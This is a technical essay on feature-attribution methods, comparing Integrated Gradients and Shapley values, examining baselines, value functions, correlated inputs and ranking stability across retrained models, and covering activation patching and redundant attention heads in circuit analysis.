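Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity. Let $f$ be the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of zeros and $x_1 = 1$. If $x_2 = 0.5$, then $x_2$ determines the output along the whole line from the baseline to the input, so it gets the full attribution of 0.5. If $x_2$ rises to 3, $x_1$ determines the output instead, and the attribution to $x_2$ falls to zero even though raising $x_2$ never lowers the output. Baseline Shapley gives $x_2$ 0.25 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the second case and call the choice between the two methods' answers somewhat subjective.

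There is a continuous route from one method to the other. Sundararajan and Najmi divide the journey of each input from baseline to final value into $m$ equal steps, treat every step as a player, and apply the Shapley value. For $x_1 x_2^2$ the share of $x_1$ works out as

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{6m}.$$

With one step this is 1/2, with two it is 5/12, and as the steps shrink it approaches 1/3. So the two methods differ in whether they use the values between the baseline and the input.

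A builder can choose between the two methods by asking whether a feature's intermediate values are meaningful. If $x_2$ can only be 0 or 1, like a postcode flag, then $x_2^2 = x_2$, and the models $x_1 x_2^2$ and $x_1 x_2$ agree on every possible input. Integrated Gradients still scores them differently, because it uses gradients at meaningless values such as $x_2 = 0.5$, so Baseline Shapley is the better choice. For a quantity such as speed or dosage, intermediate values are real, and a method that ignores them loses the difference between a squared term and a linear one.

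### Repairing the uniqueness proof

Sundararajan and colleagues argued in two steps that Integrated Gradients is unique. First, certain axioms allow only path methods, which integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the input. Second, symmetry allows only the straight path. But Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) found counterexamples to the first step in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, and Lerma and Lucas (2021) had already found some to the second. The second step fails because symmetry restricts the path only when two input features have the same value and the same baseline value, so a path can be straight in those cases and bend in all others.

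The first step needs one more axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that if moving inputs from the baseline towards their actual values never lowers the output, no score may be negative. The only methods that satisfy this axiom along with efficiency, additivity and dummy are weighted averages over paths on which no input reverses direction. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley are both in this family. Integrated Gradients uses the single diagonal path, and Baseline Shapley averages over the $d!$ paths that change one input at a time from its baseline to its actual value.

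Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then give four sets of requirements that do single out Integrated Gradients:

- Among methods that use one such path, symmetry and affine scale invariance suffice.
- Among all methods that use a baseline, efficiency, additivity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality suffice.
- So do efficiency, additivity, dummy and symmetric monotonicity. The last means that if one model's output is everywhere at least as sensitive to input $j$ as another model's is to input $i$, then $j$'s score per unit of change must be at least as high as $i$'s. Networks with ReLUs need non-decreasing positivity as well, or a slightly stronger form of this axiom.
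- For smooth functions that equal their Taylor series, it is enough to divide products in proportion to their exponents and to require that the scores for better and better Taylor approximations converge to the scores for the function itself.

None of these characterizations fixes the path in advance, although Sarpong and Commey write that each of them does. The first assumes that the method uses a single path and derives which path it must be. The other three don't assume a path at all, so they are better evidence that the straight line follows from the requirements.

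Requirements written as axioms are also easier to dispute, because each set contains at least one that a reasonable person could reject. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for investors sharing a return than for the inputs of a model. They doubt that a single best method exists and suggest using the less common axioms to decide where Integrated Gradients is appropriate. A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues sets a stricter limit on what any efficient and additive method can do.

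Researchers also use Integrated Gradients inside a model, to divide an activation in one layer among the activations in an earlier one, and here there is another reason to favour the straight line. *Interpretability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks that such attributions stay consistent when a layer's coordinates change, and argues that only the straight path meets this condition. A straight line remains straight after the axes rotate. Switching on one coordinate at a time gives different paths for each choice of axes, which is awkward if the model's features don't lie along individual neurons.

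### What the axioms leave open

None of these lists of axioms specifies the baseline. For $x_1 x_2^2$ at $(1,1)$, changing the baseline from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ makes both methods give 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ now differs. In the refused loan example, the applicant had an income of 40, a debt of 8 and a flagged postcode, for a score of 14. If the baseline is instead a successful applicant with an income of 45, a debt of 5 and the same flag, who scored 25, income gets −5, debt −6 and the postcode 0. Both sets of attributions satisfy every axiom, but her income counts strongly in her favour with a baseline of zeros and against her with this one.

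Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, such as a black image for a model that recognises objects. An input can give a near-zero output and still contain signal. Someone could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, but if that photograph were the baseline, the attributions would partly describe the microscope. With a black baseline, a pixel that is already black always gets zero attribution, so the fur of a black cat can never get any. Sarpong and Commey prefer a blurred or average image. For decisions about people, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest giving the baseline the applicant's own values for anything she cannot change, as with the postcode above. Where no baseline stands out, one can average over many.

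The value function matters just as much. SHAP's original definition doesn't reset absent inputs to a baseline. It uses the average output over cases that share the values of the inputs that are present. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each. Their linear model ignored seven of the ten, but all seven got nonzero scores. When they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten measurements got identical scores. No two patients then shared a value, so any single measurement was enough to identify the patient and hence the prediction. The Shapley axioms still held throughout, but they held for the game, and an input that is a dummy in the model need not be a dummy in the game. (Correlated inputs cause similar trouble, which is the subject of the next section.)

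The axioms also don't connect an input's score to the effect of changing that input. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0, so a person with $x = 1$ gets a score of +2 for their only input. They might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the output, but it would lower it, because the function peaks at $x = 1$.

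Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that anyone publishing an attribution should report. The right-hand column below shows the entries for the refused applicant, with the successful applicant as the baseline.

| Item to report | Entry for the refused loan |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and the output to divide | The lender's formula; the score, not the yes-or-no decision |
| 2. What counts as an input, and any rescaling for display | Income, debt and postcode; signed scores, not rescaled |
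| 3. Baseline | Income 45, debt 5, flagged postcode |
| 4. Value function | Absent inputs take their baseline values |
| 5. Path or choice of coalitions | All eight coalitions |
| 6. Axioms that hold and fail | The four Shapley axioms hold; proportionality fails in general |
| 7. Approximation error and random seeds | None; the calculation is exact |
| 8. Sanity checks | Random weights in the formula change the scores |
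| 9. Faithfulness or stability | Resetting one input changes the output by exactly its score |
| 10. Known failures that could apply | Another successful applicant as baseline would give other scores |

Sarpong and Commey intend this checklist for reporting results, but the first six items work better as a specification written before anyone sees the scores, because a developer who fills them in afterwards can pick the baseline that makes the model look fair. The checklist doesn't determine which baseline is right, but it helps when two tools disagree. If the tools differ in items 3 to 5, they measured different things, and their disagreement is not yet evidence about the model.

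### Is additivity justified?

People question additivity more than the other Shapley axioms. The others constrain the shares within one game, while additivity links the shares in different games, and it isn't obvious why the explanation of one model should depend on the explanation of another. Kumar and colleagues cite a textbook by game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called the axiom "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than symmetry and dummy.

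The usual defence of additivity is that models are often sums. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Feige and Rowat, 2019) points out that, under additivity, the scores for a weighted combination of models are the same combination of the members' scores. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so one can explain each tree and average the results. This works only for the output that the ensemble averages. If an ensemble averages probabilities, averaging its members' attributions gives the correct result for probabilities but not for logits.

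Kumar and colleagues themselves give a better defence of additivity by describing a rule that satisfies only the other three axioms. The rule gives dummy features nothing and divides the total equally among the others. For the loan score of 14 with a baseline of zeros, it gives income, debt and postcode 4.67 each, although income added 40 points and debt took away 16. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary for getting meaningful numbers from an additive model.

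They object that the Shapley value does no better on models that multiply their inputs. Suppose a model computes the product of its inputs, and the inputs are independent and average zero. The expected output is then zero unless every input is known, so all the inputs get equal shares whatever their size. With inputs of 10 and 0.1, each gets half of the output of 1. This is a fair complaint about the scores, but additivity doesn't cause the equal split. This is a unanimity game, so symmetry and efficiency alone determine the shares. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros also splits the output equally. Rejecting additivity wouldn't be enough to avoid the Shapley value in general either, since Young's theorem derives the same formula using consistency instead.

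Huang and Marques-Silva criticize Shapley values more harshly. They study Boolean classifiers, in which every input and output is 0 or 1, and call an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction whatever the others are. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for any number of inputs there are functions where an irrelevant input gets a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) lists further failures, including irrelevant inputs with nonzero Shapley values and relevant inputs with Shapley values of zero.

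Two small functions show both failures. For each, let $v(S)$ be the average output when the inputs in $S$ are known and the rest are equally likely to be 0 or 1, minus the average output when no inputs are known.

The first function outputs 1 unless $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. At the input $(1,1)$, the value of $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. But the Shapley values are 3/8 for $x_1$ and −1/8 for $x_2$. $x_2$ scores below zero because, when $x_1$ is unknown, learning that $x_2 = 1$ lowers the expected output from 3/4 to 1/2.

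The second function has three inputs. When $x_3 = 1$, it outputs 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is 1. When $x_3 = 0$, it outputs 1 only if $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. At $(1,1,1)$, $x_1$ is relevant because knowing $x_1$ and $x_3$ together guarantees the output, while knowing only one of them does not. The Shapley values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0, 1/8 and 3/8. The value for $x_1$ is zero because $x_1 = 1$ raises the output when $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$ but lowers it when $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = 0$, and these effects cancel in the average.

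*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes too far in concluding that Shapley values for explainability, and any tools based on them, are fundamentally flawed. A score of −1/8 correctly measures how $x_2$ shifts the expected output, and it would suit someone who wants a tool to flag every input that the formula uses. A score of zero for $x_1$ is harder to defend to a user who will read it as "not used". But the paper traces the problem partly to the coalitions included in the calculation, some of which, it argues, should not count. This is an objection to the choice of game, and one can meet it while keeping all four axioms.

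Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the inputs in $S$ guarantee the prediction, and 0 if they don't. An irrelevant input is then a dummy and gets zero, and every relevant input gets a positive score. The Shapley values become 1 and 0 for the first function, and 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3 for the second. So a builder who requires scores to reflect relevance should change the value function and keep additivity. This takes more computation, because checking whether $S$ guarantees the prediction can require trying every setting of the remaining inputs, whereas one can estimate an average from a sample.

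## Sharing credit between correlated inputs

When a hospital model receives each patient's weight in both kilograms and pounds, the credit each input gets depends on both the Shapley axioms and the value function. Researchers disagree about which of two value functions to use.

### Two ways to leave an input out

Both value functions fill in the absent inputs with values from the data and average the model's output. Let $x$ be the patient whose prediction needs explaining, $X$ a patient drawn at random, and $\bar S$ the inputs outside the coalition $S$. The marginal value function draws the absent inputs without regard to the present ones:

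$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big].$$

The conditional value function draws them only from patients who match $x$ on the present inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\big].$$

Suppose the patient weighs 70 kilograms and the entry in pounds is missing. The marginal version fills in the weight in pounds of any patient, perhaps 200. The conditional version uses only patients who weigh 70 kilograms, so it always fills in 154. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold", where the manifold is the region where realistic data lie. If the inputs are independent, the two versions agree.

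The smallest example of a disagreement is the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which never reads its second input. Let both inputs be normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$, and explain the output at $(1,1)$. Both versions give $v(\{1\}) = 1$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 1$. They differ on $v(\{2\})$, the expected output when only $x_2$ is present. The marginal version gives the plain average of $x_1$, which is 0. The conditional version gives the average of $x_1$ among cases with $x_2 = 1$, which is $r$. Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives

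$$\text{marginal: } (1,\ 0), \qquad \text{conditional: } \Big(1 - \frac{r}{2},\ \frac{r}{2}\Big).$$

At $r = 0.8$ the conditional scores are $(0.6, 0.4)$, and for exact copies they are $(0.5, 0.5)$. At $r = -0.8$ they are $(1.4, -0.4)$, so an input that the model never uses gets a negative score.

The marginal version has a different fault, which shows up in a model that uses both inputs. If the inputs are exact copies, the model $5x_1 - 4x_2$ gives the same output as $x_1$ for every real patient. At $(1,1)$ its marginal scores are 5 and −4, while the conditional scores are still 0.5 each. To get 5 and −4, the marginal version has to run the model on patients whose weight in kilograms contradicts their weight in pounds. No such patients exist, and the model wasn't trained to give sensible outputs for them.

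### Should an unread input get credit?

Kumar and colleagues call this disagreement the "indirect influence" debate. SHAP's original definition uses conditional averages, but its inventors approximated them with marginal averages, which are much easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the marginal version is the right definition, and that attempts to improve SHAP by estimating conditional averages made it worse.

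They distinguish a patient's true weight from the number typed into the model. Typing in a new weight doesn't change the other inputs. The effect of setting some inputs is therefore the average output when the remaining inputs are drawn from their usual joint distribution. This average is called the marginal value function. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how the real quantities affect one another, because the only causes involved are the model's inputs.

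This is a good argument if the question is what the model does with its inputs, but the accompanying experiments add little. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and took the correct score for each input to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. That is the marginal score, so the conditional version could not have done better.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argued for conditional scores in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. In their clearest experiment, each data point had 20 inputs, all noisy readings of one hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In the outliers, the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. A detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should have given those five inputs the highest scores. The marginal scores failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest,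 because the marginal calculation spliced normal readings together into new outliers. The conditional scores failed far less often. Splicing affects outlier detectors especially badly, since they are built to react to odd combinations.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned a copy to depend less on sex. The two networks made the same predictions for 98.5% of people. The marginal score for sex fell to zero in the second network, while the conditional scores stayed similar. Frye and colleagues call this hidden dependence, but zero is roughly right if the question is whether the network uses the sex column. It misleads only someone who takes it to mean that the predictions are unrelated to sex. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a worse problem, in which a model relies entirely on a sensitive input such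 as race for realistic people, but the marginal score for that input can be zero because the model behaves differently on unrealistic ones.

Conditional scores avoid this trick because they never use the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs. For the same reason, any two models that agree on all realistic data get identical conditional scores. A developer might want to know what would happen if the pounds column broke. A model that uses only pounds would fail and one that uses only kilograms would not, but in both models each column gets a conditional score of 0.5.

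Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, concluded that the choice depends on the application. They tested each version on the kind of problem that they thought suited it:

- **Loans.** They trained a model to predict defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by score, and reset the inputs to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking.
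- **Genes.** They took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. When they explained a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from each correlated group, the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40.

The loan result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal score is the change that resetting the input produces. The gene experiment is more informative, because the correct genes did not depend on either definition. But Chen and colleagues got similar results by fitting a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes and then computing marginal scores. This took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation.

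The marginal version therefore suits the refused loan applicant and the developer, who are asking about one model. The conditional version suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about the outcome and cares little which ones a particular model used. It can also flag a sensitive characteristic that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues found that conditional scores gave credit to body mass index in a mortality model that didn't use it. Adding it to the explanation also lowered the scores of the inputs the model did use, so conditional scores depend on which unused variables the explanation includes.

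The marginal version is also more convenient. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use it by default. Software for conditional scores exists, but the packages the paper discusses don't provide confidence intervals with established coverage.

### Using what causes what

Conditional scores treat correlation the same way regardless of which input causes the other. *Asymmetric Shapley values* drops the symmetry axiom and averages only over orders in which known causes are added before their effects. If a scale records kilograms and software converts them to pounds, the kilogram input is always added first and gets all the credit, even in a model that reads only pounds. The method doesn't need a full causal diagram, and inputs with no known causal relation can be added in any order.

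*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) uses causal knowledge without giving up symmetry. Its value function is the expected output after someone changes the real quantities in $S$ and lets the consequences follow. The four approaches give these scores for $f = x_1$ at $(1,1)$ with $r = 0.8$:

| Method | If $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | If $x_2$ causes $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Conditional | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.4) |
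| Asymmetric | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.8) |
| Causal | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.4) |

The order of the inputs can change their scores a great deal. In a census model of income, sex had a fairly small conditional score but the largest asymmetric one, because it came before marital status, occupation and working hours and was credited with what it predicted about them. The asymmetric score is useful for studying how sex is related to income, but it would be a poor guide to which columns the model uses.

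### No single ranking suits every retrained model

All of these scores describe one trained model. Correlated inputs cause a further problem when someone retrains the model, because one run may rely on kilograms and the next on pounds. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of the inputs can then have all three properties that people often expect. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the overall importance of input $j$ in model $f$, for example the average size of its SHAP score over many cases.

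- **Faithful.** The ranking puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- **Stable.** The ranking is the same for every model $f$ that the training procedure might produce.
- **Total.** The ranking decides every pair and allows no ties. (The paper calls this "complete".)

The theorem assumes only the Rashomon property. For any two inputs $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training must be able to produce a model $f$ with $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$ and another model $f'$ with $\varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$.

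To prove the theorem, suppose that a ranking has all three properties. Because it is total, it puts one of the two inputs first, say $j$. Because it is stable, it also puts $j$ first for $f'$. But $k$ is more important in $f'$, so a faithful ranking must put $k$ first, which is a contradiction.

The proof assistant Lean has checked this argument, which assumes nothing about the type of model, the attribution method or the strength of the correlation. The only open question is whether the Rashomon property holds, and sometimes it doesn't. XGBoost, a popular tree-building program, produced the same ranking for all 50 seeds when its random sampling of rows and columns was switched off, although the rankings became unstable again when each model was trained on a different part of the data. The theorem also doesn't apply to conditional scores when two inputs are exact copies, because every model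 then gives them equal scores. It still applies when the inputs are merely similar. At $r = 0.8$, for example, the model $x_1$ gives $(0.6, 0.4)$ and the model $x_2$ gives $(0.4, 0.6)$.

Caraker and colleagues also derive results that need further axioms, and these results are much less secure. One concerns gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If two inputs have correlation $\rho$, the one chosen first should have $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other. This formula assumes particular counts of how often the trees use each input, and that importance is proportional to those counts. At $\rho = 0.9$ it predicts a ratio of 5.26. The measured ratio of the counts was 1.99 for trees with a single split and 1.30 for trees three levels deep.

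The claim that ranking two correlated inputs is a coin flip also requires an assumption beyond the theorem, that the data and the training procedure treat the two inputs alike. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of cell size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped ranks in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 swapped in only 2%, because one input was clearly more important than the other.

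### How often rankings change

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. For each pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5, they counted how many of the 20 models disagreed with the majority about which input was more important. They classed a dataset as unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed on at least one pair. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 inputs and 93% for those with 20 or more.

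The paper calls 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. (It gives two conflicting figures, 32% and 60%, for the survey's chance of detecting one.) But the survey can also overcount unstable datasets. If 5% of all possible models would disagree about a pair, there is about a 7.5% chance that three or more of the 20 will disagree, which is enough to count the whole dataset as unstable. With hundreds of pairs, this could easily happen by chance. The survey shows that rankings often change somewhere in the list, but not that 68% of datasets have unreliable rankings overall.

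### Averaging over retrained models

Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to give up total rankings. Their method, DASH, trains $M$ models that differ only in their random seeds, averages each input's importance over them, and reports a tie when the data can't separate two inputs. For a pair with average difference $\bar D$ and standard deviation $s$ across the models, the test statistic is

$$Z = \frac{|\bar D|}{s/\sqrt{M}},$$

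and a value below 1.96 counts as a tie. The averaging changes only the explanation, and the deployed model stays as it was.

How many models this takes depends on the pair. Let $\Delta$ be the true average difference and $\sigma$ its standard deviation from model to model. The average over $M$ models has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, so keeping the chance of the wrong order below 5% takes about

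$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models. In simulated data, 25 were enough to bring the rate of reversals below 1%. For the two measures of cell size, $\Delta/\sigma$ was about 0.15, which calls for 120 models, and averages of 25 still swapped places 30% of the time. The paper reports no reversals at 50, but that is probably because there were only 50 models to draw from, so every average of 50 was the same one.

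A tie under this rule means that $M$ models were too few to separate two inputs, not that the inputs are equally important. With enough models, even a trivial difference becomes significant and breaks the tie, so a specification should state the smallest difference worth reporting. It should also allow $a$ to tie with $b$, and $b$ with $c$, even when $a$ is clearly ahead of $c$.

### One model or many

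Stability across retraining is not a fair requirement when the question concerns one fixed model. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that reads only kilograms, and the other half produce a model that reads only pounds. Averaged across runs, the two columns are equally important, but the hospital uses one model, and that model reads one column. Someone who needs to know which column it reads should get a definite answer, regardless of which column another model would have read.

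Caraker and colleagues concede in their discussion that the theorem is about the set of possible models and that a single deployed model has a reproducible ranking. Some of their practical claims go further. They simulated loan decisions with 25 models and found that 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants would get a different main reason depending on which model the lender consulted. They propose citing tied reasons jointly. But if the lender's model refused someone because of her salary, citing salary and bonus jointly would be less accurate, even if it was stable across models. They also describe audits based on SHAP as coin flips, which is true of audits that each train a new model. But two auditors who examine the same deployed model with the same exact method and data will get the same scores.

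For other questions, stability is essential. A biologist choosing genes for the next experiment wants a result that doesn't depend on a random seed, and so does a hospital deciding which measurements to keep collecting. A lender that retrains its model every month may also want documentation that stays true for a year. These users need the average of $\varphi_j(f)$ over training runs, but the refused applicant needs the score from one particular $f$. The theorem rules out a single total ranking that serves both, but a tool can still report the two separately.

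### Four ways to write the requirement

The person specifying the tool can choose among four outputs for a weight measurement that is given in both kilograms and pounds. In the table, the deployed model uses only the kilogram input, weight contributes 1 to the model's output, and other training runs are as likely to produce a model that uses pounds as one that uses kilograms.

| Requirement | Output | Suits | Main drawback |
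|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the credit | Kilograms 0.5, pounds 0.5 | Asking which inputs carry information | Credits an input that the model never reads |
| Credit the input used | Kilograms 1, pounds 0 | Asking how one model works | Uses the model's output on unrealistic patients |
| Report the group | Weight 1 | Asking whether weight mattered at all | Hides which column the model reads |
| Report a tie | Kilograms and pounds tied | Rankings that must survive retraining | Needs many models and may misdescribe the deployed one |

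Reporting one score for the group avoids having to decide how to split the credit within it. If the tool treats the two weights as one player, it always fills them in together, so their values are always consistent. The marginal and conditional versions can still give that player different scores, but they give the same score if weight is independent of the other inputs and the model adds its effect to theirs. Someone still has to decide which inputs form a group. The calculation also has to treat the group as a unit, because adding up the sizes of the separate scores can greatly overstate the group's contribution. For the model $5x_1 - 4x_2$ at $(1,1)$, the marginal scores are 5 and −4, so their sizes add up to 9, although weight contributes only 1.

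A requirement can combine two of these outputs. For the hospital model, it could read: "If two inputs agree for every patient in the data, give the pair one score, and state separately which of them the deployed model reads."

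## Reporting components that back each other up

Components within a model can duplicate each other's work, just as correlated inputs can duplicate information before it reaches the model. In the earlier example of two attention heads that both supply the correct answer, switching off either one alone changes nothing. A tool that looks for a circuit, the subset of components and connections said to perform a task, might report one of these heads, both or neither. Which it reports depends largely on whether it breaks a working run of the model or repairs a broken one.

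### Noising and denoising

Researchers ablate a component by overwriting its activation with an uninformative value and measuring how the output changes. They often use the component's average activation over a set of prompts (mean ablation) rather than zero, because later layers may rely on its usual level of activity. Activation patching instead uses the component's activation from a run on another prompt. This gives researchers more control, because the two prompts can differ in a single fact.

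Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The answer to the first, the clean prompt, is "Rome", and the answer to the second, the corrupted prompt, is "Paris". Both prompts are English sentences that ask for a location, so swapping activations between them picks out only the components that deal with the landmark. The swap can go in either direction:

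- **Noising** runs the model on the clean prompt and overwrites a component with its corrupted activation. If the answer breaks, the component was necessary.
- **Denoising** runs the model on the corrupted prompt and overwrites a component with its clean activation. If the correct answer returns, the component was sufficient.

A component can pass the denoising test without being the whole circuit. A late component's clean activation already reflects the output of the earlier components that feed it, so restoring that activation can be enough to recover the model's behavior even while the earlier components stay corrupted.

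### OR and AND

Suppose a component $B$ determines the output and reads two others, $A_1$ and $A_2$, which are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The two tests give opposite results depending on how $B$ combines $A_1$ and $A_2$.

| Run | $B = A_1$ OR $A_2$ | $B = A_1$ AND $A_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 |
| Clean, with $A_1$ noised | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with $A_1$ denoised | 1 | 0 |
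| Corrupted | 0 | 0 |

When either of two components is enough to produce the output (OR), noising one of them in the clean run changes nothing, so a tool that noises components one at a time misses both. Denoising either one in the corrupted run fully restores the output. When both components are needed (AND), noising either one destroys the output, but a tool that denoises components one at a time misses both because restoring only one has no effect.

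The Shapley value detects components that back each other up, but it can't distinguish an OR from an AND. Let $v(S)$ be the value of $B$ when only the components in $S$ have their clean activations. In an OR, the first component added to $S$ raises $B$ from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. In an AND, only the second component added raises $B$. Averaging over both orders gives each component 1/2 in both cases.

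The difference shows up in the interaction between the two components, which is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave out:

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

The interaction is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ for OR and $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = +1$ for AND. If $B$ adds its inputs, the interaction is 0. A negative value means that the components can substitute for each other, and a positive value means that each depends on the other.

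In a larger model, the interaction between two components also depends on what the others are doing. An interaction index summarises it in one number. The Shapley interaction index, for example, calculates the same difference with each possible set $S$ of other components already present, and takes a weighted average:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big].$$

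Many circuit papers measure the performance lost when components are removed instead of the performance when they are present, which reverses the sign for a pair, so OR has +1 and AND has −1. With more than two components, the starting point can matter more than this sign convention. Suppose any one of three heads is enough for the right answer. If all three heads start off, every pair has an interaction of −1. If the test starts from the working model, removing any two heads changes nothing, so every pair has an interaction of 0, and the redundancy shows only when all three are removed. The Shapley interaction index averages these two values to give −1/2. A requirement on interactions should therefore state the starting point and the largest group of components that the tool must test.

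### Backup heads and three criteria for circuits

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) were surprised to find redundant attention heads in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* examines how the model supplies the missing name after "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a task they call indirect object identification. They measured the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", which averaged 3.56 over many such sentences.

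They worked backwards from the output and found three "name mover" heads that copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence, along with other heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. They then removed all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't missed any heads doing the same job. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, which they named backup name movers, now had the largest direct effects on the answer.

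They therefore proposed three criteria for a circuit $C$. Let $M$ be the whole model, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference after mean-ablating everything outside $C$.

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit performs the task about as well as the model: $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Circuit completeness.** The two still agree after the same damage to both: $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every subset $K$ of the circuit.
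- **Minimality.** Every component $v$ in the circuit matters in some situation: there is a subset $K$ of the other components for which $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

In the OR example, a circuit containing only $A_1$ is faithful because it gives the same output as the model. It is incomplete because removing $A_1$ from the model leaves $A_2$, which still produces the answer, while removing $A_1$ from the circuit leaves nothing. The circuit with both components is complete, and it is also minimal because each component becomes essential once the other is removed.

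The final circuit had 26 heads and recovered 87% of the model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. A smaller circuit, which left out the backups and some heads that work against the correct answer, had a gap of only 0.1. A builder who required faithfulness alone would have preferred the smaller one. Testing for completeness exposed its missing heads, since removing the name movers damaged it far more than it damaged the model. The larger circuit passed when random subsets or whole groups of heads were removed, but it also proved incomplete when a search for the most damaging subsets found one with a discrepancy of 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. Checking every subset of 26 heads would take about 67 million tests, so a builder can rarely prove that a tool meets this criterion, even though one bad subset is enough to show that it doesn't.

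### Causes that removal misses

The difficulty with components that back each other up is older than neural networks. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) presents it as a weakness of the counterfactual theory of causation, under which an event is a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so neither throw counts as a cause. This is called overdetermination. In a related case, called preemption, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later.

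Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption and argues that removing one component at a time finds the main cause but not the backup. If the backup compensated fully, as Billy's rock does when Suzy doesn't throw hers, this method would find neither. It can still find main components in language models because backups usually compensate for only part of the lost effect.

The distinction between the two cases also limits the comparison with OR gates that Heimersheim and Nanda suggest for backup heads. In an OR gate, both components are active on the clean prompt, so denoising either one restores the behavior. A preempted backup may be inactive on the clean prompt. Denoising then copies over that inactive state and restores nothing, so a researcher has to remove the main component first.

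Mueller acknowledges that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components more often have additive effects, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. But Mueller argues that missing even a few redundant components matters, even if the search is faster, because if models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the search will keep missing the same kinds.

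In another of the essay's examples, from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not always transitive, and a tool that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the final output can leave out steps that explain how the others work.

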